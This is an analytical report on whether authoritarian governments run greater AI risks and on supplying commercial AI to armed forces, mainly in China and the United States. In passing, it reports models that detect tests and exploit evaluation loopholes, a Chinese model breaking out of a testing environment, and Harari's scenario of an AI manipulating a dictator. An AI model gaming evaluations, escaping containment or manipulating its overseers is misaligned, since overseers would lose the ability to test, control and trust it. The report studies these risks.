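# Authoritarian Government, AI Safety and the Military Use of Commercial AI

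## What is being claimed, and the terms of the debate

Researchers, officials and company executives disagree about two questions concerning artificial intelligence (AI) and state power. The first is whether a country's form of government affects how dangerous its AI is. For example, does the way the Chinese state treats bad news make a Chinese laboratory more likely to cause a disaster than an American one with an equally capable system? The second is whether companies that build AI for the general market should supply it to armed forces, and on what conditions. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from China and the United States.

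Whether authoritarian states run greater AI risks is a separate question from whether companies should supply AI to the military. Someone may think that closed political systems handle dangerous technology badly and still hold that no company should help any government fight. Another person may think that the form of government makes little difference to AI accidents, and want American companies to work for the Pentagon simply because a country needs defending. The two questions are still connected. If authoritarian states run greater AI risks, democracies have a further reason to keep their armed forces ahead, and a company that withholds its model makes that harder. If open societies are safer partly because their companies can refuse the government, a democratic government that punishes a refusal weakens its own advantage.

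A safety asymmetry is a difference in AI risk between two states that comes from their forms of government and not from the capability of their AI. A country with weaker models may suffer fewer serious failures simply because its models can do less, whatever its politics. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers asserted an asymmetry of this kind in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They saw an "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes would originate in China, and gave three reasons: the Communist Party's haste to develop AI, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information about accidents. Two of these reasons might apply to authoritarian states in general, but evidence from China alone cannot show that they do, because China differs from most such states in size, wealth and technical skill.

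### What makes a state authoritarian

An authoritarian state is one in which citizens cannot remove their rulers through competitive elections and the rulers restrict the press, the courts and independent association. Such states restrict information and limit companies' choices, and both features are relevant to AI.

Restricted information includes more than what newspapers may print. Malika Talgatova, a political scientist, argues in *Information Control in Autocracies* that an autocrat's survival depends on managing the information that flows to him as well as from him. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) found that many recent dictatorships rely less on mass violence than on persuading the public that the rulers are competent, while they buy off or censor the informed people who know better. An engineer who has watched an AI system fail is one of these informed people,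 and a visible accident damages the rulers' reputation for competence. Rulers also face an information problem, because subordinates and citizens hide bad news from rulers who punish it, and the rulers then act on false reports. This problem is different from censorship. A ministry that censors an accident may still have a full and accurate file on it, but if its own officials have lied to it about the accident, it has no such file and doesn't know what to fix.

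Corporate choice is a company's ability to refuse a government customer, or set conditions on a sale, without ruinous consequences. It depends on whether courts will hear a case against the state, whether private customers can replace lost government revenue, and whether executives risk detention. China's policy of civil-military fusion, which draws civilian companies, universities and technology into military development, is the usual example of limited choice. Limited choice need not make AI more dangerous, since a company that cannot refuse the army may also be unable to refuse a safety inspector.

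Both features are matters of degree. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) scores countries on liberal democracy from 0 to 1. It was produced for the V-Dem Institute, a research centre in Gothenburg that draws on the judgements of country experts. For 2025, Denmark scored 0.88, the United States 0.57 and Singapore 0.36, and China was in the bottom tenth of countries. The report counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but 21 countries are so close to the dividing line that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

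The American score had been 0.85 in 2015, and its fall took the country out of V-Dem's liberal democracy category. The size of the decline is open to dispute. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* reports that two other rating bodies also lowered the United States' score for 2025, but by much less. Freedom House lowered it from 84 to 81 out of 100, and the Economist Intelligence Unit from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10. Some academics reject such ratings altogether. But all three ratings fell, which is enough to make a simple contrast between a free America and an unfree China too crude for this report.

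The two features can also vary separately, as they do in Singapore. On the component of V-Dem's index that measures checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law, Singapore scores 0.77 and the United States 0.75, a gap well inside the margin of error. But Singapore ranks far below the United States on press freedom. Reporters Without Borders' 2026 index of 180 countries places Singapore 123rd, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore holds 123rd place in 2026 RSF press freedom index* (2026), and the United States 64th, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. World Media Group's *2026 RSF World Press Freedom Index* lists China 178th. A company in Singapore may therefore be able to rely on the law about as well as an American one, while a local reporter who hears of its failures is much less free to publish them.

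However, neither index measures whether a company can refuse a defence ministry. The V-Dem component is the closest available substitute, but a rough one. Independent courts can still side with the government, as American judges did in September 2026 in one of two cases over the Pentagon's treatment of the AI company Anthropic.

### Four kinds of risk

"AI risk" is too broad a term for comparing states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses. Drexel and Withers use a different scheme, which usefully includes the conditions under which people develop AI: competitive pressure, weak safety cultures, and how long engineers remember past failures. A state's form of government could plausibly affect all of these. To compare states, however,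 it helps to divide the risks into four kinds, according to what goes wrong and who intends it.

An accident is a failure that unintentionally harms people. A standard example is a self-driving car that does not recognise a pedestrian. CNAS (2022) stressed that such failures are common. It noted that machine-learning systems break easily even in ideal conditions, and that one log already held more than 1,200 reports of problems, from car accidents to biased hiring decisions.

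Loss of control is a more radical failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report also found that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release. Government secrecy would make this worse, but the problem begins in the developer's own testing.

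Deliberate misuse by the state differs from both, because the system works as its operators intend. Surveillance is the main example. In *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), an economist observes that autocracies may come to look less violent as they acquire better technology for discouraging unrest before it starts. More reliable engineering does not reduce the danger of such misuse and probably increases it. Democratic governments also buy surveillance systems, though their courts and newspapers have more chance to expose abuse.

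Military failure occurs when AI in a weapon, an intelligence system or a command post errs, causing deaths or widening a conflict. Drexel gives the example of a weapon that mistakes a school for a bunker. *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, adds that armed forces create new risks of escalation when they deploy many AI tools during a crisis. Three things set military failures apart from other AI accidents. An enemy is trying to make the system fail. The other side may read a malfunction as an attack. Armed forces also keep their failures secret, even in democracies, so a free press offers less protection than it does with civilian products.

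A state may do badly on one of these and well on another. A government that inspects every chatbot before release, censors news of any failure, and runs AI cameras in every street might have fewer consumer accidents than its rivals but far more misuse. One with a free press and no inspectors might have more accidents and less misuse. Governments that distrust each other over weapons and surveillance can also share a fear of AI systems that nobody controls. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, reported in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing, although it remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological advancement. Two years later, three American specialists travelled to China to discuss loss of control with Chinese counterparts. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, presented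 that risk as a common cause for the two countries just before their presidents met.

### Having accidents and hiding them

Hannah Kelley, who has written with Drexel on Chinese AI, told an interviewer that Beijing takes more care to hide accidents than to avoid them. Her remark, in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, joins two charges that need separate evidence. The number of accidents on the public record is the number that happen multiplied by the share that become known:

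recorded accidents = actual accidents × share disclosed

Suppose an open state has 100 accidents in a year and 60% become public, while a closed state has 200 and 10% become public. The public record then contains 60 accidents in the open state and 20 in the closed one, so the closed state looks three times as safe when it is half as safe. If the closed state had only 50 accidents and 10% became public, the record would contain five. The closed state would then be safer, even though it hid 90% of its accidents. Proof of censorship therefore shows that a state discloses a small share of its accidents, but not how many it has. Anyone who wants to show that closed states have more accidents needs evidence that a censor cannot suppress.

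Concealment may nonetheless cause accidents later, through what Kelley and Drexel call "disaster amnesia". They argue that Americans grew wary of technology through hard lessons, while the Chinese media teach no such lessons, so public optimism goes unchecked. The argument is plausible, but it depends on who the failure is hidden from. If a government hides a failure from the public but gives its engineers a frank account, the engineers can still learn from it, though voters and customers cannot press for change. If junior staff hide the failure from their superiors, nobody learns from it. Kelley also points out that people who raised the alarm about earlier Chinese health crises, including the doctors in Wuhan, suffered harassment and detention. The threat of such punishment makes this second kind of concealment more likely, because it discourages the people who would otherwise tell both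 the public and the state.

Public records of AI incidents are thin almost everywhere. Incident disclosure means a developer's report, to the public or a regulator, that its system caused harm or nearly did. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group from Chinese institutions, assessed the public arrangements of 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Its definition of an incident includes harm from the use of AI as well as from its failure, so even a complete count would mix accidents with misuse. It also excludes military AI. Nobody can currently rank countries by their AI accident rates from public records, and the records of military failures are even poorer.

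### Why armed forces want commercial AI

For most of the last century, a defence ministry that wanted a missile wrote a specification and paid a contractor to build it. Frontier developers, meaning companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level, instead train general-purpose models mainly for civilian customers. These models can write software, summarise documents or analyse images, and users frequently adapt them to particular fields. A military buyer connects such a model to classified data and to its own software, and may train it further on military tasks. After this work, a model that checks code for a bank can also sort intelligence reports for a general staff.

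Few governments could easily build an equivalent themselves. Developers have announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars and employ most of the skilled staff. Participants at expert meetings summarised by FAS (2026) worried that advanced capability is concentrated in private companies while governments remain largely responsible for oversight and crisis response. FAS's *Converging Risks* describes AI as already becoming a factor in military decision-making and nuclear stability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) also buys from civilian suppliers, although established defence firms still lead in AI-related contracts.

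This route leaves the supplier with unusual influence after the sale. A missile maker has no say over targets, but an AI company can forbid certain uses of its model through a usage restriction in its contract or general policy, and it can train the model to decline certain tasks. The Pentagon objects to such limits and demands an "all lawful uses" term, which would let it use a model for anything the law permits. It can also pressure a supplier through a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that the supplier's products endanger national security. The designation bars those products from defence work, including work by the Pentagon's other contractors.

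### How the two questions became joined, 2018 to 2026

The debate over supplying AI to the military became widely known in 2018, when Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. The debate over authoritarian regimes and AI accidents developed separately. CNAS called in April 2022 for the United States and China to act on AI accidents, and ChatGPT's release that November gave the subject a mass audience. In May 2023, Drexel and Kelley's *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), published in Foreign Affairs, compared China's AI programme with the Soviet nuclear industry before Chernobyl. That November, 28 countries acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration that AI could do catastrophic harm, and *Catalyzing Crisis* followed in June 2024. The two debates converged in February 2026, when the Trump administration designated Anthropic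 a supply-chain risk after the company maintained its objections to mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. A federal judge in California ruled that summer that the Pentagon had acted illegally in punishing the company for its criticism. An appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

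## The case that closed political systems run greater AI risks

People who think that authoritarian states run greater AI risks argue mainly that these states discourage people from reporting failures, and seldom that their engineers are worse. If a state punishes people who report failures, engineers learn less from each failure, officials hear of it late, and the public cannot press anyone to fix it. Some writers add that rulers who rely on AI to understand their own country will be misled by it, or even fall under its influence.

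### Drexel and Kelley on China

In their Foreign Affairs article, Drexel and Kelley focused on accidents that engineers might cause in the near term rather than on the fear of a superhuman machine. Their examples included the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms briefly erased a trillion dollars in share value, and an experiment in which drug researchers used AI to design 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in under six hours. They wrote that such accidents could happen anywhere but that the danger was greatest in China.

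Drexel and Kelley base part of their case on attitudes toward AI. In a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, nearly four in five Chinese respondents expected more benefit than risk from AI, against 35% of Americans. Drexel and Kelley added that Chinese technology companies still took pride in moving fast and breaking things. But Kelley told Joe Webster that optimism alone does not make China more dangerous. She worried about its source, a loose safety culture combined with disaster amnesia. After a train spilled toxic chemicals in Ohio in 2023, reporters covered the accident heavily and legislators worked on new safety rules. In China, by contrast, the two argue that business owners who neglect safety are rarely held accountable.

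Drexel and Kelley also argue that a country trying to catch up in AI will take risks that the leader would not, and Beijing wants China to be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. But a democracy that trailed in AI would also be tempted to take those risks, and China would no longer be tempted if it took the lead. Rushing to catch up is therefore a reason to expect greater risk from closed political systems only if a one-party state can push its engineers harder than a democracy could. Drexel and Kelley think it can, and they cite the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's forced drive to industrialise, during which an estimated 30 million people starved.

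The strongest part of their case is that local officials have career reasons to hide problems. An official who reports a problem may lose his post, but if he hides it, he may have moved on before anyone finds out. In the 1990s, at least a million Chinese people contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed early reports for years, and many of them were later promoted. Kelley said that whistleblowers have essentially no protection in China and rarely succeed in informing the public, so anyone considering speaking out can expect severe punishment and little effect.

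Drexel and Kelley anticipated the objection that Chinese models were too far behind to be dangerous. They answered that people can steal or copy an advanced model and strip out its safety features. The objection has since become weaker, because Chinese models have improved. In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, Daniel Remler (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems for coding, reasoning and carrying out tasks.

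*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) also criticizes the Drexel and Kelley article for its effect on American policy, listing it among works that use an arms race with China to justify abandoning established safety thresholds. This is a fair warning about how politicians may use the article, but a less fair account of what it advises. Drexel and Kelley said that the United States, as the pioneer, also faced a high risk of damaging failures, and they urged American companies and officials to strengthen their safety work.

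### From noticing a fault to fixing it

Much of this argument concerns three steps for correcting a recurring fault in an AI system. If a program that runs a power grid sometimes misreads a sensor, for example, someone has to notice the fault, someone has to report it to a person with the power to fix it, and that person has to act. These steps have probabilities n, r and a. If all three are needed, the chance that any one occurrence leads to a correction is p = n × r × a.

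The expected number of occurrences, E, follows from this. The fault must occur at least once. With probability 1 − p nobody corrects it, and the wait begins again, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E. Solving for E gives 1/p:

expected occurrences up to correction = 1 / (n × r × a)

The figures in the following table are invented. They assume that engineers in both states are equally good at noticing faults.

| | Noticed (n) | Reported (r) | Acted on (a) | Expected occurrences |
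|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open state | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Closed state | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 8.3 |
| Closed state whose rulers always act | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Same, with better reporting | 0.5 | 0.72 | 1 | 2.8 |

With these numbers, the fault occurs three times as often in the closed state before anyone corrects it. After five occurrences, the chance that the fault remains is about 11% in the open state and 53% in the closed one. Central power lets a ruler order a solution as soon as he hears of a problem, but this helps little if he seldom hears of any. The closed state matches the open one only when r reaches 0.72.

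The problems Drexel and Kelley describe affect different parts of this chain. Hurried testing lowers n, punishing whistleblowers lowers r, and mismanaging a crisis lowers a. Suppressed memory instead stops one company's correction from reaching the others. If ten Chinese companies ran the same faulty system and shared what they learned, the fault would occur an expected 8.3 times in total before all ten fixed it. If each had to discover the fault alone, the expected total would be 83.

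The calculation also assumes that each occurrence is independent of the last, which favours the closed state because an official who suppresses one report will probably suppress the next. Suppose half of the closed state's laboratories report faults with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but the first group needs five occurrences and the second 25, so the mean rises from 8.3 to 15. A few workplaces where staff are very afraid to report faults can therefore cause most of the harm.

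Two limits matter more. First, the chain describes faults that recur. A single catastrophe leaves no chance to fix the fault afterward, so the useful reports are those of warning signs and near misses beforehand. Second, the chain need not pass through the state. In both Shanghai and San Francisco, a programmer who finds an error in a chatbot usually tells a manager in the same company, which has commercial reasons to fix it. Politics lowers r when a report would embarrass an official or attract an official's attention.

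Nobody has measured r for AI faults in either country. A contributor to the forum discussion *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, who had run classes at a Chinese university, thought the list of censored topics was short and people could probably discuss catastrophic AI risk freely. This is one person's impression, and discussing a risk in a seminar is much safer than reporting that a particular ministry's system has failed. Even *China won't win the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that is fairly sympathetic to Chinese oversight, predicts that a worried employee would have to speak "up" to the Party and would probably suffer for speaking "out" to the public. It also suggests that officials placed in companies to watch for dangerous AI might ignore a problem, since nobody wants to be a troublemaker.

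### Evidence from 2023, and from one country

Drexel and Kelley wrote six months after ChatGPT's release, before most Chinese work on AI safety. Kelley wondered whether Beijing's support for international standards was only for show, and Drexel told Webster that the Chinese writers on AI safety seemed peripheral. That description is now out of date. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington research institute, described how a small group of Chinese scientists who had worried about AI since the late 2010s gained powerful allies. The resulting body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, gives prominent roles to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Sheehan had already reported in 2024 that safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing. Even Drexel and Withers, in their CNAS report that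 year, acknowledged some early awareness of AI safety in China.

These developments weaken Drexel and Kelley's claims about attitudes far more than their claims about reporting. A famous scientist may warn ministers about loss of control without making it any safer for a junior engineer to report an official's mistake. Remler, writing in 2026, also denies that China's AI rules are about safety in the Western sense. They require models to reflect "socialist core values", and an official framework from 2025 lists challenges to the existing social order among its safety risks. But rules that serve political control can also expose technical faults. Companies must submit public AI products for a security assessment, and officials can see training data. Whether this exposes faults depends more on what inspectors look for in practice than on why the Party wanted inspections.

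A harder objection to answer is that Drexel and Kelley generalise from one country to authoritarian states as a whole. They conclude that the most acute risks of catastrophe come from authoritarian states, but apart from Chernobyl and COVID-19, almost all their cases are Chinese. They also chose cases that went badly. A fair comparison would include Chinese projects that went well and accidents in democracies at a similar level of income. China industrialised very quickly while it was poor, and any country doing so might have had many accidents.

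*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, offers a more general reason to expect trouble. In its mathematical model, a dictator represses his opponents, which makes him safer today but raises the stakes for him in the future. He therefore values loyalty over competence in his subordinates, and bad decisions become more likely. Even a calculating ruler in a state with strong institutions can end up in an information bubble this way.

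That mechanism is not specific to China. If it is right, though, authoritarian states should differ, with the worst errors where rulers have the most to fear from losing power. The paper's examples, such as the Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation of Cambodian farms, are ruinous choices by leaders. The model leaves open whether the same pressure affects engineers testing software.

### What rulers learn from AI

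So far the danger has come from people who keep silent about AI, but AI may also mislead the people who govern with it. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) argued that AI could erase many of democracy's practical advantages, because dictators had always struggled to process all the information they collected and machine learning might do it for them.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace disagreed in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). Governments need to find out whether their policies work. Democracies learn this from elections, protests and newspapers. Authoritarian rulers suppress these sources and rely instead on petitions, secret opinion polls and statistics, which ambitious officials falsify. During Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which he had presented as a triumph of big data and AI, some officials moved villagers into city apartments to improve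 the figures, and the villagers fell back into poverty. A machine-learning system trained on such figures would wrongly classify the policy as a success.

The error can also reinforce itself. Suppose the police train a system to find dissidents from past arrest records. The system picks out people who resemble those already arrested, the police arrest more of them, and the new arrests go into the next round of training. Democratic police forces can make the same mistake, as Farrell and his co-authors acknowledge, but the people they wrongly suspect can complain in public and sometimes win. In an authoritarian state, the system reproduces the officials' prejudices, and no outsider can safely correct the officials or the system.

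Henry Farrell later described the essay's bold statements as "plausibility claims". In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023), he reported a test by Eddie Yang, a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to judge political sensitivity. Because citizens censor themselves, the model's training data poorly represented what they might say in a crisis. Training it on more Weibo posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users wrote more freely, improved its accuracy considerably.

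Yang's results support the claim that repression degrades a government's data, but they also suggest that censors can partly compensate by using data from abroad. Yang tested how well a censor's tool recognises dangerous speech, not whether leaders who use AI make worse decisions. One reader of Farrell's post doubted that poor data mattered much, arguing that the Communist Party has ruled since 1949 with the help of informants and local reports and may not need an accurate picture of public opinion.

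### The calibration dilemma

Surveillance creates a related problem even when the data are good. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and the police must choose the score at which they act. If they set this threshold low, they harass innocent people, and if they set it high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

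Because opponents who threaten a regime are rare, even an accurate test for finding them will flag mostly innocent people. If ten people in a population of a million are threats, a test that catches 99% of threats and clears 99% of everyone else will probably find all ten. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000 innocents, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. If the police raise the threshold until the test flags 0.1% of innocent people but catches only seven of the ten threats, they will have about 1,000 innocent suspects to investigate instead of 10,000, but they will miss three opponents.

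This arithmetic would apply equally to a democracy that screened its whole population. Anastasopoulos and Lian think authoritarian states are distinctive in how people behave around the test. Citizens learn which words and routes attract attention and avoid them. Local officials hide alerts when Beijing wants stability and inflate them when it wants vigilance. Companies that sell the systems exaggerate their reliability. The government then swings between tightening controls and suddenly relaxing them, which the two scholars call "threshold whiplash".

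The main example is China's Health Code, which gave people a green, yellow or red code during the pandemic. A red code could stop someone from travelling or leaving home. Errors sent healthy people into quarantine, often with no workable way to appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. Nationwide demonstrations followed that November, and in December Beijing abandoned most of its restrictions.

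The Henan case shows how easily officials could abuse the system, but it was not a prediction error, since the codes apparently did what the officials wanted. The later protests are also weak evidence about algorithms, because people had lived under lockdowns for almost three years and had many other reasons to be angry. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI strengthens repression in some settings, particularly when the police already know whom they are looking for.

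All of this concerns how a state uses AI, not how safely it develops it. A government may run a wasteful and unjust surveillance system while its laboratories test new models carefully. The dilemma may limit one kind of harm if the errors discourage the government from trusting its AI systems. The dilemma supports the view that closed states misuse AI and misread their citizens, but it gives no reason to expect that a Chinese model will escape its developer's control.

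### A single ruler to manipulate

In his later book *Nexus* (2024), Harari turns to loss of control and describes dictators as probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to the book). In the past, rulers often became puppets of subordinates who controlled what they heard. Harari argues that an AI system that replaced those subordinates could gain the same hold over the ruler.

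Harari contrasted dictatorships with democracies in *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview with the Romanian news site SpotMedia. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". According to *Will AI shape our political future*, Deccan Herald's review of his book, Harari thinks a surveillance system built to protect an autocrat could become powerful enough to act against him.

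In an interview with SpotMedia, Harari repeated his earlier worry that AI might make Soviet-style central control work better than its rivals, and said that bots could ruin the public conversation on which democracy depends. His point about capture is narrower. It depends on an AI system that can manipulate a head of state and has some tendency to do so. It also depends on how far power is divided in practice, because a democracy that leaves an urgent military decision to one person has the same weakness for that decision. Dictators are also well aware of the danger from subordinates. Harari says in the same interview that a dictator doesn't want to build a machine that is stronger than he is and beyond his control, which gives him a reason to keep AI under tight control.

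### Who would do the alignment work

Finally, OscarD (2025) argues in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that if China overtook the United States in AI, the leading project would by default put less effort into preventing an AI takeover. Most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, has come from the West, and OscarD believes that far fewer people in China understand the danger of a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

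OscarD also expects that any Chinese lead would be narrow, because the United States is currently ahead, and that both countries would then be racing, with neither willing to pause. An American lead could be large enough for American developers to slow down at the crucial moment, though OscarD doubts that they would.

Little of this follows from China's form of government. OscarD admits that the West does a larger share of alignment research partly because it leads in AI research generally. If China gained the lead by hiring more researchers, some would presumably work on alignment, and the gap would shrink. A political explanation would require evidence that the Chinese state discourages such work, and the rise of Yao and his colleagues is evidence that it doesn't. OscarD also sees one advantage in a Chinese lead. The state would probably have brought its developers under central control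 by then, which could reduce racing among them and leave more time for safety, although OscarD thinks the effect would be fairly weak.

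## The case for central control, and the case that regime type matters little

OscarD's point that a state in control of its developers could stop them from racing one another is part of a wider argument for central control. Its supporters can concede that an authoritarian government hears less bad news than an open one, because they think it can do more about the news it hears, by blocking a model's release, ordering several companies to slow down at once, or closing a project without waiting for a legislature or a court. Other writers think the form of government matters little in either direction. They attribute the danger to what AI systems can do, how fiercely developers compete and how carefully they work, none of which they think depends mainly on whether a country holds elections. Both arguments oppose Drexel and Kelley, but they also conflict with each other, because the form of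 government matters a great deal if central control makes AI safer.

### One gatekeeper for many developers

Central control looks most attractive when there are many developers. Suppose that each of n companies has a probability p of releasing a dangerous model in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five companies and p = 10%, this comes to about 41%, even though each company is fairly careful. If an inspector must first approve every model and stops four out of five dangerous ones, p falls to 2% and the total to about 10%.

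Nothing in this calculation requires an authoritarian state. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) compares the testing of AI models with clinical trials for new drugs, which democracies also demand. An authoritarian government's advantage is that it can impose such a system quickly and with little resistance. The American government still relies on consent. Under an executive order of June 2026, companies can choose whether to let the government examine their most powerful models up to thirty days before releasing them to trusted partners (Ferren and Nguyen, *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*).

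### How China's registry and security assessment work

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has run an algorithm registry since March 2022. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, major platforms must file details and their own assessment of any system that recommends videos or articles to users and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They must update the entry when the system changes, and a major update can trigger a security review. In August 2022 the regulator published the first batch of entries, from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Similar rules for synthetic media and generative AI added identity checks and human review of politically sensitive functions.

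*Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a more demanding procedure, set by a 2023 regulation, for companies that want to offer a chatbot to the public. A company must register the model with the government, screen the training data, and test the model with thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model must give "correct" answers to at least 90% of them. The company then waits for regulators to review the results and give their approval. At first, some companies waited several months, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

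A 90% pass mark is better suited to censorship than to safety. A model can get 200 of 2,000 questions wrong and still pass, which may be tolerable to a government that cares about the general direction of public debate. But if a model failed equally often on requests for help with a biological weapon, someone who made ten such requests would have a 65% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, assuming the failures were independent. The test also takes effort away from other work, since teaching a model the approved account of politics does not stop a criminal from using it to hack a bank.

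Chinese regulation has since spread beyond political content. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) lists rules on labelling AI-generated material, strict rules for companion chatbots, and emerging safeguards for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Knight and Singer report that an official framework of September 2025 went further, warning that AI might make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to develop, or copy itself beyond human control. But they found more rhetoric than policy on such dangers, and judged that China lacked America's technical means of measuring them.

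Even a system built for censorship gives officials useful experience. Sheehan writes that Chinese regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, and that they learned a great deal from years of devising tests and reviewing the results. A government that already has a register, a testing procedure and trained staff can add questions about pathogens or hacking sooner than one that must create all three in an emergency.

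### Whether the centre knows what to stop

A pseudonymous contributor, DMMF, started a forum discussion about China's AI ambitions. One commenter suggested that Beijing might hold back language models because they threatened its censorship. Another, who had spent almost a decade in China, dismissed Chinese restraint as sour grapes because a country that was far behind could promise caution without giving anything up. By 2026 Chinese models were good enough that China would have to give something up to be cautious.

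That November, the Bloomberg reporters Luz Ding and Mark Anderson described an example of this in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. After the Ministry of Commerce proposed to ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI released advanced models with a reduced ability to attack computer systems. The proposal was still a draft, so the companies apparently changed their products before any ban took effect.

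This looks like central control at its best, but American companies had also limited access to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, for example, kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. Beijing's motives were mixed too. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft covered 23 AI technologies, and a ministry spokesperson said it would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. An export ban restricts transfers abroad, but it would not stop a company from building and using the same model inside China.

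A government must also learn of a danger before it can act. As the earlier calculation of reporting chances showed, a ruler who always acts on faults gains little if he seldom hears of them. Knight and Singer give an example from genetics. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in China, revealed the birth of twins whose genes he had secretly altered to try to protect them from HIV. The government, they write, first hailed his work, then punished him after scientists at home and abroad protested. Beijing later outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and required central approval for research on human gene editing. The state acted forcefully once it understood the problem, but by then the twins had been born.

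Approval before release leaves a similar gap, because it comes after the developer has trained the model and used it internally. Luz Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute. If a model did this in its developer's own laboratory, the regulator might not learn of it unless the company reported it.

A central government may be able to force workers to report mistakes. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, that fear of punishment had once kept Chinese aviation workers from doing so. American regulators had solved the same problem by protecting people who came forward. Ding found in his early interviews that China had instead increased the punishment for staying silent, and that its reporting had become as rigorous as that of the United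 States.

This is a serious answer to Drexel and Kelley, who treat fear as a cause of silence. However, a regulator can punish silence about an incident only if it learns of the incident in some other way. Passengers, air traffic controllers and flight recorders may reveal an airline's mistake, whereas a failed test in an AI laboratory may leave no trace outside the company's own files.

The state must also keep up its controls. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how Beijing judged the country's technology and economy. The events of 2026 fit this pattern. In March, Beijing reportedly curbed the use of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, in government agencies and state-run companies (Semafor, *'HALO' trade comes for China*, 2026). Chinese developers narrowed the American lead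 that summer, and the export proposal followed in the autumn.

If controls loosen again whenever Beijing thinks China is falling behind, they will be weakest when developers have the most reason to hurry. When a central authority relaxes controls, the change also affects every company at once. In the five-developer example, the yearly risk would rise from 10% back to 41% if the inspector stopped inspecting.

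### Competition between companies and countries

People who think the form of government matters little usually start with competition. A developer that spends another three months on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, whether it is based in Hangzhou or San Francisco. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that a race, or even talk of one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

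Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that the race between America and China began as a fiction and to a significant extent remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West, and that many of its promoters stand to gain from investment or looser regulation. He thinks the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, is between companies that are mostly American. If he is right, much of the pressure on an American laboratory to shorten its tests would exist even if China had no AI industry.

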